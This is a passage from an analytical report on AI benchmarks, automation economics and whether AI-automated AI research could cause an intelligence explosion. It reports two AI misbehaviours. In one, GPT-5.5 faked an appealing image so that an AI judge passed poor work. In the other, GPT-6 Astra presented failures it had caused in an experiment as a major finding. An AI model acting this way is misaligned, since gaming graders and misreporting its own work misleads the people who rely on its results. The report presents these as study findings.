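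Guessing would score 50 percent, so Fable 5 got a little over a third of the way from guessing to human performance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The result is fairly good evidence that the model was worse than people at predicting these researchers' preferences, but weaker evidence about research judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If experts in a field share a prejudice, a model with better judgment would lose points for not sharing it.

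Two explanations for the gap between proofs and judgment lead to different forecasts. One is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the attempts, so AI will stay weak wherever that is impossible. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The other is that AI's judgment is also improving, but from a lower starting point, and few people have measured it. The improvement on METR's design task and the Riemann proof both slightly favor the second explanation. Alpöge credits Claude with ideas about which direction to take in the proof, as well as with working out his ideas. But the proof may be weaker evidence about other sciences, because a bad idea fails quickly and cheaply in mathematics, while in most sciences finding out that an idea was bad can use up a grant.

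### What this means for the speed of science

If AI is superb at some steps of research and mediocre at others, the steps it does well should get faster and work should pile up at the rest. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of this in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week.

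If someone who works 45 hours a week put all seven saved hours back into equally productive research, their output would rise by about 18 percent. But people aren't very good at estimating how long a task would have taken them without help, and two of the three organizations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI.

About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. This seems right, though a longer backlog isn't always a bad sign, since it might just contain more good ideas.

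The speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the speed of progress in science as a whole. A mathematician can go from an idea to a verified theorem without leaving the computer, and the main delay after that is the time people take to understand the result. A biologist with a promising enzyme still has to grow cells. Even an AI that matched the best biologists at every mental task would have to wait for the cells to grow, unless it found a way to learn the same thing from fewer experiments.

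Judgment about which hypotheses to test becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten is right, so it makes one discovery a month. It will still make one a month if AI lengthens its list of untested hypotheses from 50 to 500 without improving the choice among them. If AI helps it choose so that two in ten are right, it will make two a month with the same staff and equipment.

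## How to judge whether AI does expert-level economic work at scale

Most experts do paid work outside science, such as drawing up contracts, designing kitchens, editing films and balancing accounts. Three kinds of test, each stricter than the last, can show whether AI does this sort of work. The first measures whether professionals, judging blind, prefer AI's version of a single task to a person's. The second measures whether AI can complete a whole paid project that a client would accept. The third measures whether output or employment in the economy has changed. AI could do very well on single tasks for years before any effect appeared in national statistics.

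### Professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of single tasks. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, such as lawyers, film editors and real estate agents, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task includes a request and some reference files, and takes an expert about seven hours.

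For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by people and by models, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that the top figure was 70.9 percent by December 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was about 74 percent in a later update.

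Because this measure counts ties as successes for the model, a model that equals professionals will score somewhat above 50 percent. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, two equally good professionals will each win or tie 60 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's score is therefore above parity unless more than two-fifths of its comparisons were ties. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both wins alone and wins plus ties, so anyone who compares one model's wins with another's wins plus ties will see a change that didn't happen. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a version that rates models against each other, which is useful for tracking progress but doesn't by itself show whether any of them matches a professional.

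The grading wasn't perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues say that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, which could have let graders identify the models. Two human graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, so the results depend a fair amount on the graders' taste.

A win rate also leaves out how bad the losses are. An accountant who writes slightly better reports than a colleague three times out of four, but invents a figure in every twentieth report, won't keep the job. GDPval's requests also contain all the necessary context, which is rare at work, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less. The tasks don't involve conversation with anyone, either.

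On single tasks, progress looks gradual. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for abrupt gains on more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, and a lot of evidence for a "rising tide" across many tasks at once. The study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of work.

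### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete jobs that freelancers have already done. Its 240 projects come mostly from professionals on the freelancing site Upwork and include architecture, product design, animation, video games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

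An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, then produces a deliverable. Three people compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work for six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent), most of them small. At the freelancers' prices, it would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

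The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score rose sixfold in about nine months. Some of the increase came from the setup, because the three newest models had better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. Mazeika and colleagues had already found steady improvement when they compared the agents' failed projects with each other, so the recent rise is probably another case of gradual progress that near-zero scores had hidden.

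GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9 percent of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5 percent of RLI projects. The greater length of RLI projects probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI doesn't fall as the time a human needs rises, whereas METR found that it does for software. A time horizon therefore can't summarize this kind of work. The type of task seems to matter more. Current models can write code or make digital art in minutes, but they struggle to transcribe music or playtest a game, and they are bad at noticing when a building looks different from one picture to the next.

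RLI also shows how a test of economic work can indicate a jump in capability that didn't happen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about older models, which passed on about 3 percent of projects. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, while human judges gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. By the AI judge's scores, the pass rate had risen about sixfold, when by human scores it had roughly doubled.

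Even a perfect score on RLI wouldn't mean AI could do all remote work, because the projects exclude anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about GDPval, RLI and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect better scores to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do whole professions. APEX-Agents consists of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, and the best model now scores 75.5 percent, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

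### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

A company can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on its own work and grading it as it would grade an employee. Epoch AI has done this with tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the grade as the share of Epoch's requirements that the work meets, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

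Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard for analyzing a data center.

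A model can meet 82 percent of the requirements and complete none of the tasks, because missing one requirement fails the task. If each task had 20 independent requirements, a model with an 82 percent chance of meeting each one would complete about 2 percent of tasks, and a model with a 97 percent chance would complete about half. Grades could therefore rise steadily for several more model generations before Epoch's staff started handing many tasks to models, and the staff might then hand over a lot of them within a year.

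The missing requirements also tend to be the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Only a reader who knows the subject would catch this mistake, and checking for such errors can take much of the time the AI saved.

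No model passed any task, but this slightly understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task as AI masters it, the best models will always fail everything that remains. The number of tasks dropped this way would be a better measure of progress, and so far it is one. The October version had only 11 tasks, all from one research organization, so the exact averages are weak evidence.

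### Use, revenue and output

Surveys of AI use are the easiest evidence of scale to find and to overrate, because they count users without measuring how much of their work AI does. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and over 60 percent do in computing and publishing. A firm can count as a user even if it only uses AI to write newsletters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that about 53 percent of the population has adopted generative AI, a level it reached faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

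A better question is whether AI now does work that people used to do. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a survey in which one in five workers said that AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, which 7.1 percent of workers reported. So AI is replacing human work on some tasks, but only a small minority of workers report this for any one task.

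Software is where AI should have had the largest effect by now. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release now involves about twice as much coding as before. The releases may be better, but some of the extra code is probably waiting for review, and some may be for features that nobody needed. The change in the industry therefore looks dramatic or modest depending on whether one measures coding activity or releases.

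Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers have to decide that AI is worth paying for. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Todd points out that the combined growth rate would rise even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

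OpenAI's growth has since slowed. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Press reports in September had put it at $70 billion, but Axios later explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does. Mixing the two methods could create a false $20 billion jump or hide a real one.

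OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue in July, which is only about a tenth of one percent of world output. The benefit to users is larger. Stanford HAI estimates that US consumers alone got $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it, and output statistics mostly miss this.

High revenue doesn't show broad capability either. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from a few fields where the best models are especially valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and software. Its benchmark, on which the best model scores 12 percent, therefore leaves out insurance, real estate and government. If the prediction is right, AI could become one of the largest industries in the world while most professions change slowly.

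Employment shows even less effect from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts are about 1 percent of the six-month total. The count misses cuts that companies don't attribute to AI and jobs that employers never created. It may also include cuts by companies that overhired and prefer to blame AI. But a large effect on employment should be visible whatever reasons companies give, and so far it isn't.

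On the strictest test, then, AI clearly hasn't passed. What remains unclear is whether that shows that the transition is far away.

### Why almost complete automation can have modest effects

Suppose AI takes over part of a job and does its part instantly, while a person does the rest at the usual speed. If AI does half the work, the person can finish twice as much. If AI does 95 percent, each piece of work takes the person a twentieth of the time, so output can rise at most 20 times. At 99 percent, it can rise at most 100 times. Only at 100 percent does the human limit disappear. If *s* is the share of the work that AI does, the limit is

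greatest possible output = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine.

These limits ignore the time it takes to check AI's work. In GDPval, an average task takes an expert seven hours, and comparing two versions takes over an hour. If a professional spends an hour checking each AI version and has to redo half the tasks from scratch, the average task takes 4.5 hours, so output rises by a bit more than half. If AI's work were always good enough but still had to be checked, output would rise sevenfold. A better model would then not increase output further until someone trusted it enough to stop checking.

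What this means for a transition depends on how automation proceeds. The following invented example compares two ways.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share, rising by 20 points a year | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Greatest possible output | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | No human limit |
| AI's share, if the human part halves each year | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
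| Greatest possible output | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

In the first case, AI takes over the same amount of work each year, but output rises modestly at first and then very steeply. It grows by a quarter in the first year of automation, doubles in the fourth, and after that is no longer limited by human labor. Output still wouldn't become infinite, because it would then be limited by other things, such as equipment, customers and computing power.

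In the second case, output doubles every year with no burst at the end. So the argument for a sudden economic transition depends on the last few percent of the work being about as easy to automate as the rest. If each remaining piece is harder than the one before, the effects could be quick without being sudden. RLI and Epoch AI's test results suggest that the remaining pieces are hard for today's models, but they can't show whether one improvement would solve many of them at once.

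### What economists add

Amdahl's law is too rigid for a whole economy, because people can partly replace scarce work with plentiful work. A firm that can't get enough of an architect's time might ask AI for fifty designs and have the architect pick one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so more of one is worthless without more of the other. The higher *σ* is, the more easily one kind of work can replace another.

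The standard model is in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Suppose that all tasks are equally important, that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and that machine work becomes so cheap that it is effectively unlimited. As long as *σ* is below 1, output is still limited:

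greatest possible output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − *σ*))

With *σ* at zero, this is Amdahl's law. With *σ* at 0.5, the limit is squared, so automating half of all tasks could multiply output by up to 4 instead of 2, and automating 95 percent by up to 400 instead of 20. With *σ* at 1 or above, there is no limit, even if people still do some tasks. Someone who expects AI to have huge effects before it can do everything may simply think work is more flexible than someone who expects small effects does.

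When *σ* is below 1, spending also moves toward whatever is still scarce. That is why farming, though heavily mechanized, is now only about 1 percent of the US economy, and the same could happen to the work AI does best. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate, much as in the second case in the table.

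Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model with such "weak links" to the history of US automation. Growth speeds up in their model, but output is only about 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. But they calibrated the model on machines that could each do only a few things. If AI can learn the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did, history will be a poor guide to how long the weak links last.

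Another group of models comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In these models, as in the earlier example of a ten-step project, one bad step can ruin the whole project. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks together or not at all, even when machines improve smoothly.

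Suppose a product takes two steps and is worth $100 only if both are done right. A worker gets each step right 80 percent of the time, so the product is good 64 percent of the time and worth $64 on average. A machine gets a step right 95 percent of the time but adds $13 to the cost of each step it does. Automating one step raises the average value to $76, a gain of $12, which doesn't cover the $13 cost. Automating both raises it to $90.25, a gain of $26.25, slightly more than the $26 cost. As the machines improve, a firm will automate neither step until they are nearly 95 percent reliable, and then automate both at once.

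Dependencies between tasks can delay the effects of AI for a long time, and can also make them arrive abruptly. The lack of a large effect on employment in 2026 is what we would expect whether AI gets past these bottlenecks in 2028 or never does.

### The work between tasks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. Narayanan thinks that even full automation of every task people can specify wouldn't bring a discontinuity, because people would keep the work between tasks, such as noticing that a report is needed, finding out what the client really wants, and telling the sales department when the plan changes. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor expect jobs to consist increasingly of specifying tasks and controlling AI. They compare this to industrialization, when much factory work changed from manual labor to operating and monitoring machines.

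This fits the evidence so far quite well, since in GDPval, RLI and Epoch AI's test, a person had already worked out what needed doing. Enthusiasts make the same exception. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, which he says are just one part of most jobs.

Narayanan's argument supports a limit on the size of AI's effects better than it supports their gradual arrival. If work between tasks takes up 20 percent of the average week, Amdahl's law limits output to 5 times its level without AI. That is still an enormous gain, and AI could deliver most of it quickly. If AI went from doing 20 percent of the work to 80 percent in two years, the limit would rise from 1.25 times to 5 times, an abrupt economic change by historical standards. The argument also depends on people keeping a substantial share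 of the work. If only five minutes of signing things remained in a 40-hour week, one person could in principle do the work of 480.

The main reply is that AI may also learn to do the work between tasks. Deciding what to do next is a cognitive skill like any other, and developers can train models in it once they can simulate a workplace. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how AI differs from earlier machines. People who did calculations for a living could move to jobs that calculators couldn't do, but an AI with general skills could learn the new jobs too. On this view, moving from doing tasks to specifying them protects people from replacement only temporarily.

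There is already evidence against the idea that work between tasks is beyond AI in principle. The ORGWorld benchmark tests models on simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they work without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of these days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20 percent. If the days are independent, Fable 5.2 would complete a five-day week without a failure only about 16 percent of the time. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes offices difficult, such as a colleague who agrees to a plan and then ignores it.

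AI researchers have tended to treat jobs as more than the sum of their tasks. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116. They attribute the 69-year gap to the time deployment takes. Confusion may explain some of it, since rewording the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years, but that leaves most of the gap unexplained. Neither date deserves much weight, because such surveys have badly underestimated AI.

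Tracking the human hours spent on each unit of finished work as models improve would do more to settle the dispute. Suppose a firm needs 10 hours of human time per project, then 5, 3, 2.2 and 2.1 with successive generations of AI. The hours are leveling off at about 2, as we would expect if Narayanan is right, and the firm's output per person can rise about fivefold at most. If the hours instead fall from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.6, AI is also taking over the work between tasks. The first two figures are the same in both series and the third is close, so we would need data from later generations to tell them apart.

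Software companies could probably supply such figures now, since they record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change. The gap between coding activity and releases is a rougher measure of the same thing. It should persist or widen if review and coordination are lasting bottlenecks, and close if AI is learning to do them.

Wages would also help show whether AI is taking over the work between tasks. If people keep that work and it limits how much else gets done, pay should keep rising for those who are good at it. If AI is taking it over, pay for project managers and team leaders should eventually weaken along with pay for the people they direct.

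The most direct experiment would be to give an AI a job instead of a list of tasks. A company would give the AI and a new employee the same inbox, budget and vague objective for three months, and count the hours other people spent explaining things to each of them, correcting their work and cleaning up after them.

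## How AI research done by AI could produce a sudden rise

Automating AI research would affect the speed of AI progress more than automating any other job, because better AI would help build better AI. Whether this feedback loop could produce a sudden rise in capability depends on its strength.

Automating AI research could cause a sudden rise in capability partly because AI could supply so many researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so this is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Millions of copies of one model would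 also probably duplicate each other's work more than millions of different people would.

AI can help with hardware too, but new chips and data centers take years to build. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, so most of the debate is about improving software alone, with the number of chips roughly fixed.

### The feedback equation

Let *A* be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much AI work it gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant, the standard equation is

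growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* determines how much research speeds up when effort increases. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent *β* determines how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, effort depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, doubling *A* also doubles *E*, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and everything depends on the ratio

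*r* = *λ* / *β*

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1. With *λ* equal to 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is about 0.71 times for an *r* of 2 and 1.35 times for an *r* of 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, software quality grows as follows.

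| Months since full automation | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 36 | 5.3 | 8 | 68 |
| 40 | 6 | 10 | 1,800 |

The three cases are identical after a year. In the last column, a company that releases one model a year would have successive releases at 2, 5.8 and 68. The third would look like a jump to anyone who extended the trend from the first two, even though the equation is smooth throughout. In this report's terms, the rise is a change of pace that keeps getting larger.

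The rise would look even more sudden if companies kept their best research models to themselves. In interviews by Field and colleagues, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected this, while a fifth expected public release. The reasons given for withholding the models included not wanting to help competitors and lacking the computing power to serve the public.

With an *r* of 2, the equation gives infinite quality after 41 months. This won't happen, because physical limits would bring *r* below 1 at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that improvements come in steps, because the AI has to build and train its successor before the successor can contribute. Quality can become infinite in finite time only if the length of these steps shrinks toward zero. If the first step takes two years and each later step takes half as long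 as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into four years. If no step can be shorter than some minimum, such as a month, quality can't become infinite in finite time.

The rise can still be extremely abrupt. Suppose each step takes three months and increases the AI's quality by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, quality goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year.

Ord also notes that when *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor rather than in its intelligence. A company with a thousand times as many mediocre AI researchers wouldn't necessarily have crossed a new capability threshold. But it could have them work on making AI more capable as well as cheaper, so Ord considers the efficiency model something of a lower bound.

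### What researchers know about *r*

Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a slowdown.

Averaging the central estimates gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

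A *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Computing power was growing rapidly over the same period, and the estimates probably credit researchers with some of its effects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high. Even if *r* is 1.4, a *λ* of 1 would lengthen the 17 months to almost two years.

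The data have other problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighboring fields. Existing estimates also track how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently companies run them. Economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here.

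Other errors make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements to a model after pretraining and to the software around it. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. So the true *r* could be above or below 1, and the evidence for an explosion after full automation is suggestive at best.

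### From staff uplift to faster progress

Long before full automation, AI can speed up research by making people more productive. In an April 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff estimated their productivity uplift at about fourfold on average. The company estimated that this less than doubled the speed of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas. It said that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the same fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

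A simple power law shows how far apart these estimates are:

progress multiplier = uplift^*a*

For Anthropic, 40^*a* = 2, so *a* is about 0.19. For Greenblatt, 4^*a* = 1.75, so *a* is about 0.40.

| Uplift | Multiplier with *a* = 0.19 | Multiplier with *a* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 5.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

The choice between Greenblatt's exponent of 0.40 and Anthropic's makes a modest difference at today's uplift but a much larger one later. A tenfold speedup takes an uplift of about 300 with Greenblatt's exponent and about 200,000 with Anthropic's. Greenblatt has also suggested an exponent of about 0.55 for AI that makes researchers faster at everything they do. With that exponent, a twofold speedup would take an uplift of 3.5.

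The exponent *a* has the same role as *λ* in the feedback equation. With the *λ* of 1.40 from above, a fourfold uplift would speed up software progress sevenfold, which nobody at Anthropic reports. If instead *r* is 1.4 when researchers and their computing power grow together, and labor accounts for 40 percent of the effect, then the *r* for labor alone is only 0.56 with computing power fixed, and progress slows down even after full automation. This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic and Greenblatt were estimating overall progress, some of which comes from larger training runs, so the exponent for software alone should be higher.

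### Whether experiments limit the loop

A power law assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less efficiently. If it can't, the shortage puts a hard limit on progress, as happens when people must do the last part of a job. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor replaces computing power using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave different results.

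A sudden rise depends largely on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose a useful test of an idea takes 1 percent of the computing power of a full run. A company with a fixed supply of chips can then do at most 100 tests in place of one full run. Better algorithms don't raise that limit, because they make the tests and the full run more productive by the same factor. If small experiments are enough, the limit mostly disappears. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better.

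Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that a run can last three months or more, and AI researchers can't shorten it by thinking faster, however many of them there are. They could instead keep improving a finished model, or find ways to reach the same capability with less training. Nobody has good evidence on how much either would help.

Diminishing returns are easier to observe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on people fell much more slowly, and each 1 percent of speedup cost an estimated $2,500. The agents' result comes from a single run on one small problem, but it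 shows why many cheap AI researchers might achieve less than the same number of human researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how the loop could produce a brief spurt. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the computing power needed for training falls by nearly half, and further improvements to the same process barely reduce it. Progress then returns to its old pace from a higher level, so this would be a true jump, unlike the explosion in the table.

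The acceleration may also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as optimizing code. Software would then improve rapidly while broad expert-level capability lagged behind. But AI systems skilled only at such tasks might still discover a better general way for models to learn, which would extend the gains to other tasks.

Some economists reply that rapid automation can overcome bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three coauthors in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research produces explosive growth even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The model shows that such growth is possible in principle, but nobody has measured which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

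### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Many improvements to AI algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale. This matters for a software explosion because training compute, which has been growing rapidly, would then grow far more slowly than software.

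Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how this inflates *r*. In his invented example, a new technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient. By the time someone measures its value, companies are doing much larger runs, and it makes those four times as efficient. Most of the apparent progress in algorithms in this example comes from having more computing power.

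Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because he guesses that AI companies compare algorithms only months or a year apart. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 on three times the computing power of its 2025 model, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match it. The 2026 algorithms then look 3.3 times as efficient. The company can remove the bias by training a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 amount of computing power. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 times that amount to match this model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

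These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate the effect of a small correction. Estimates of *r* are proportional to the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so reducing the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers *r* by about a quarter. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to roughly 0.9 to 1.4. Davidson is probably right that this objection doesn't rule out an explosion, but *r* is close enough to 1 that a correction of this size could bring it below 1, and estimates that compare algorithms many years apart may need a larger correction.

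A better reply is that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply were fixed, researchers or their AI systems would look for algorithms that get more out of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent, since they can't afford large runs.

### The case that the loop is too weak

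The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that as ideas get harder to find, AI may have to improve merely to stop progress from slowing. On this view, AI could help a lot with research while progress stays steady.

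Cunningham and colleagues also find that today's loop is too weak to sustain itself, but by a smaller margin. By their estimates, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that doubling research effort doubles the rate at which efficiency improves, after accounting for the growing difficulty of research. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort.

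Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI went from giving no uplift to giving the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, the uplift grew by about 9 percent per point. Growth of 15 percent per point would have required an almost twelvefold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high.

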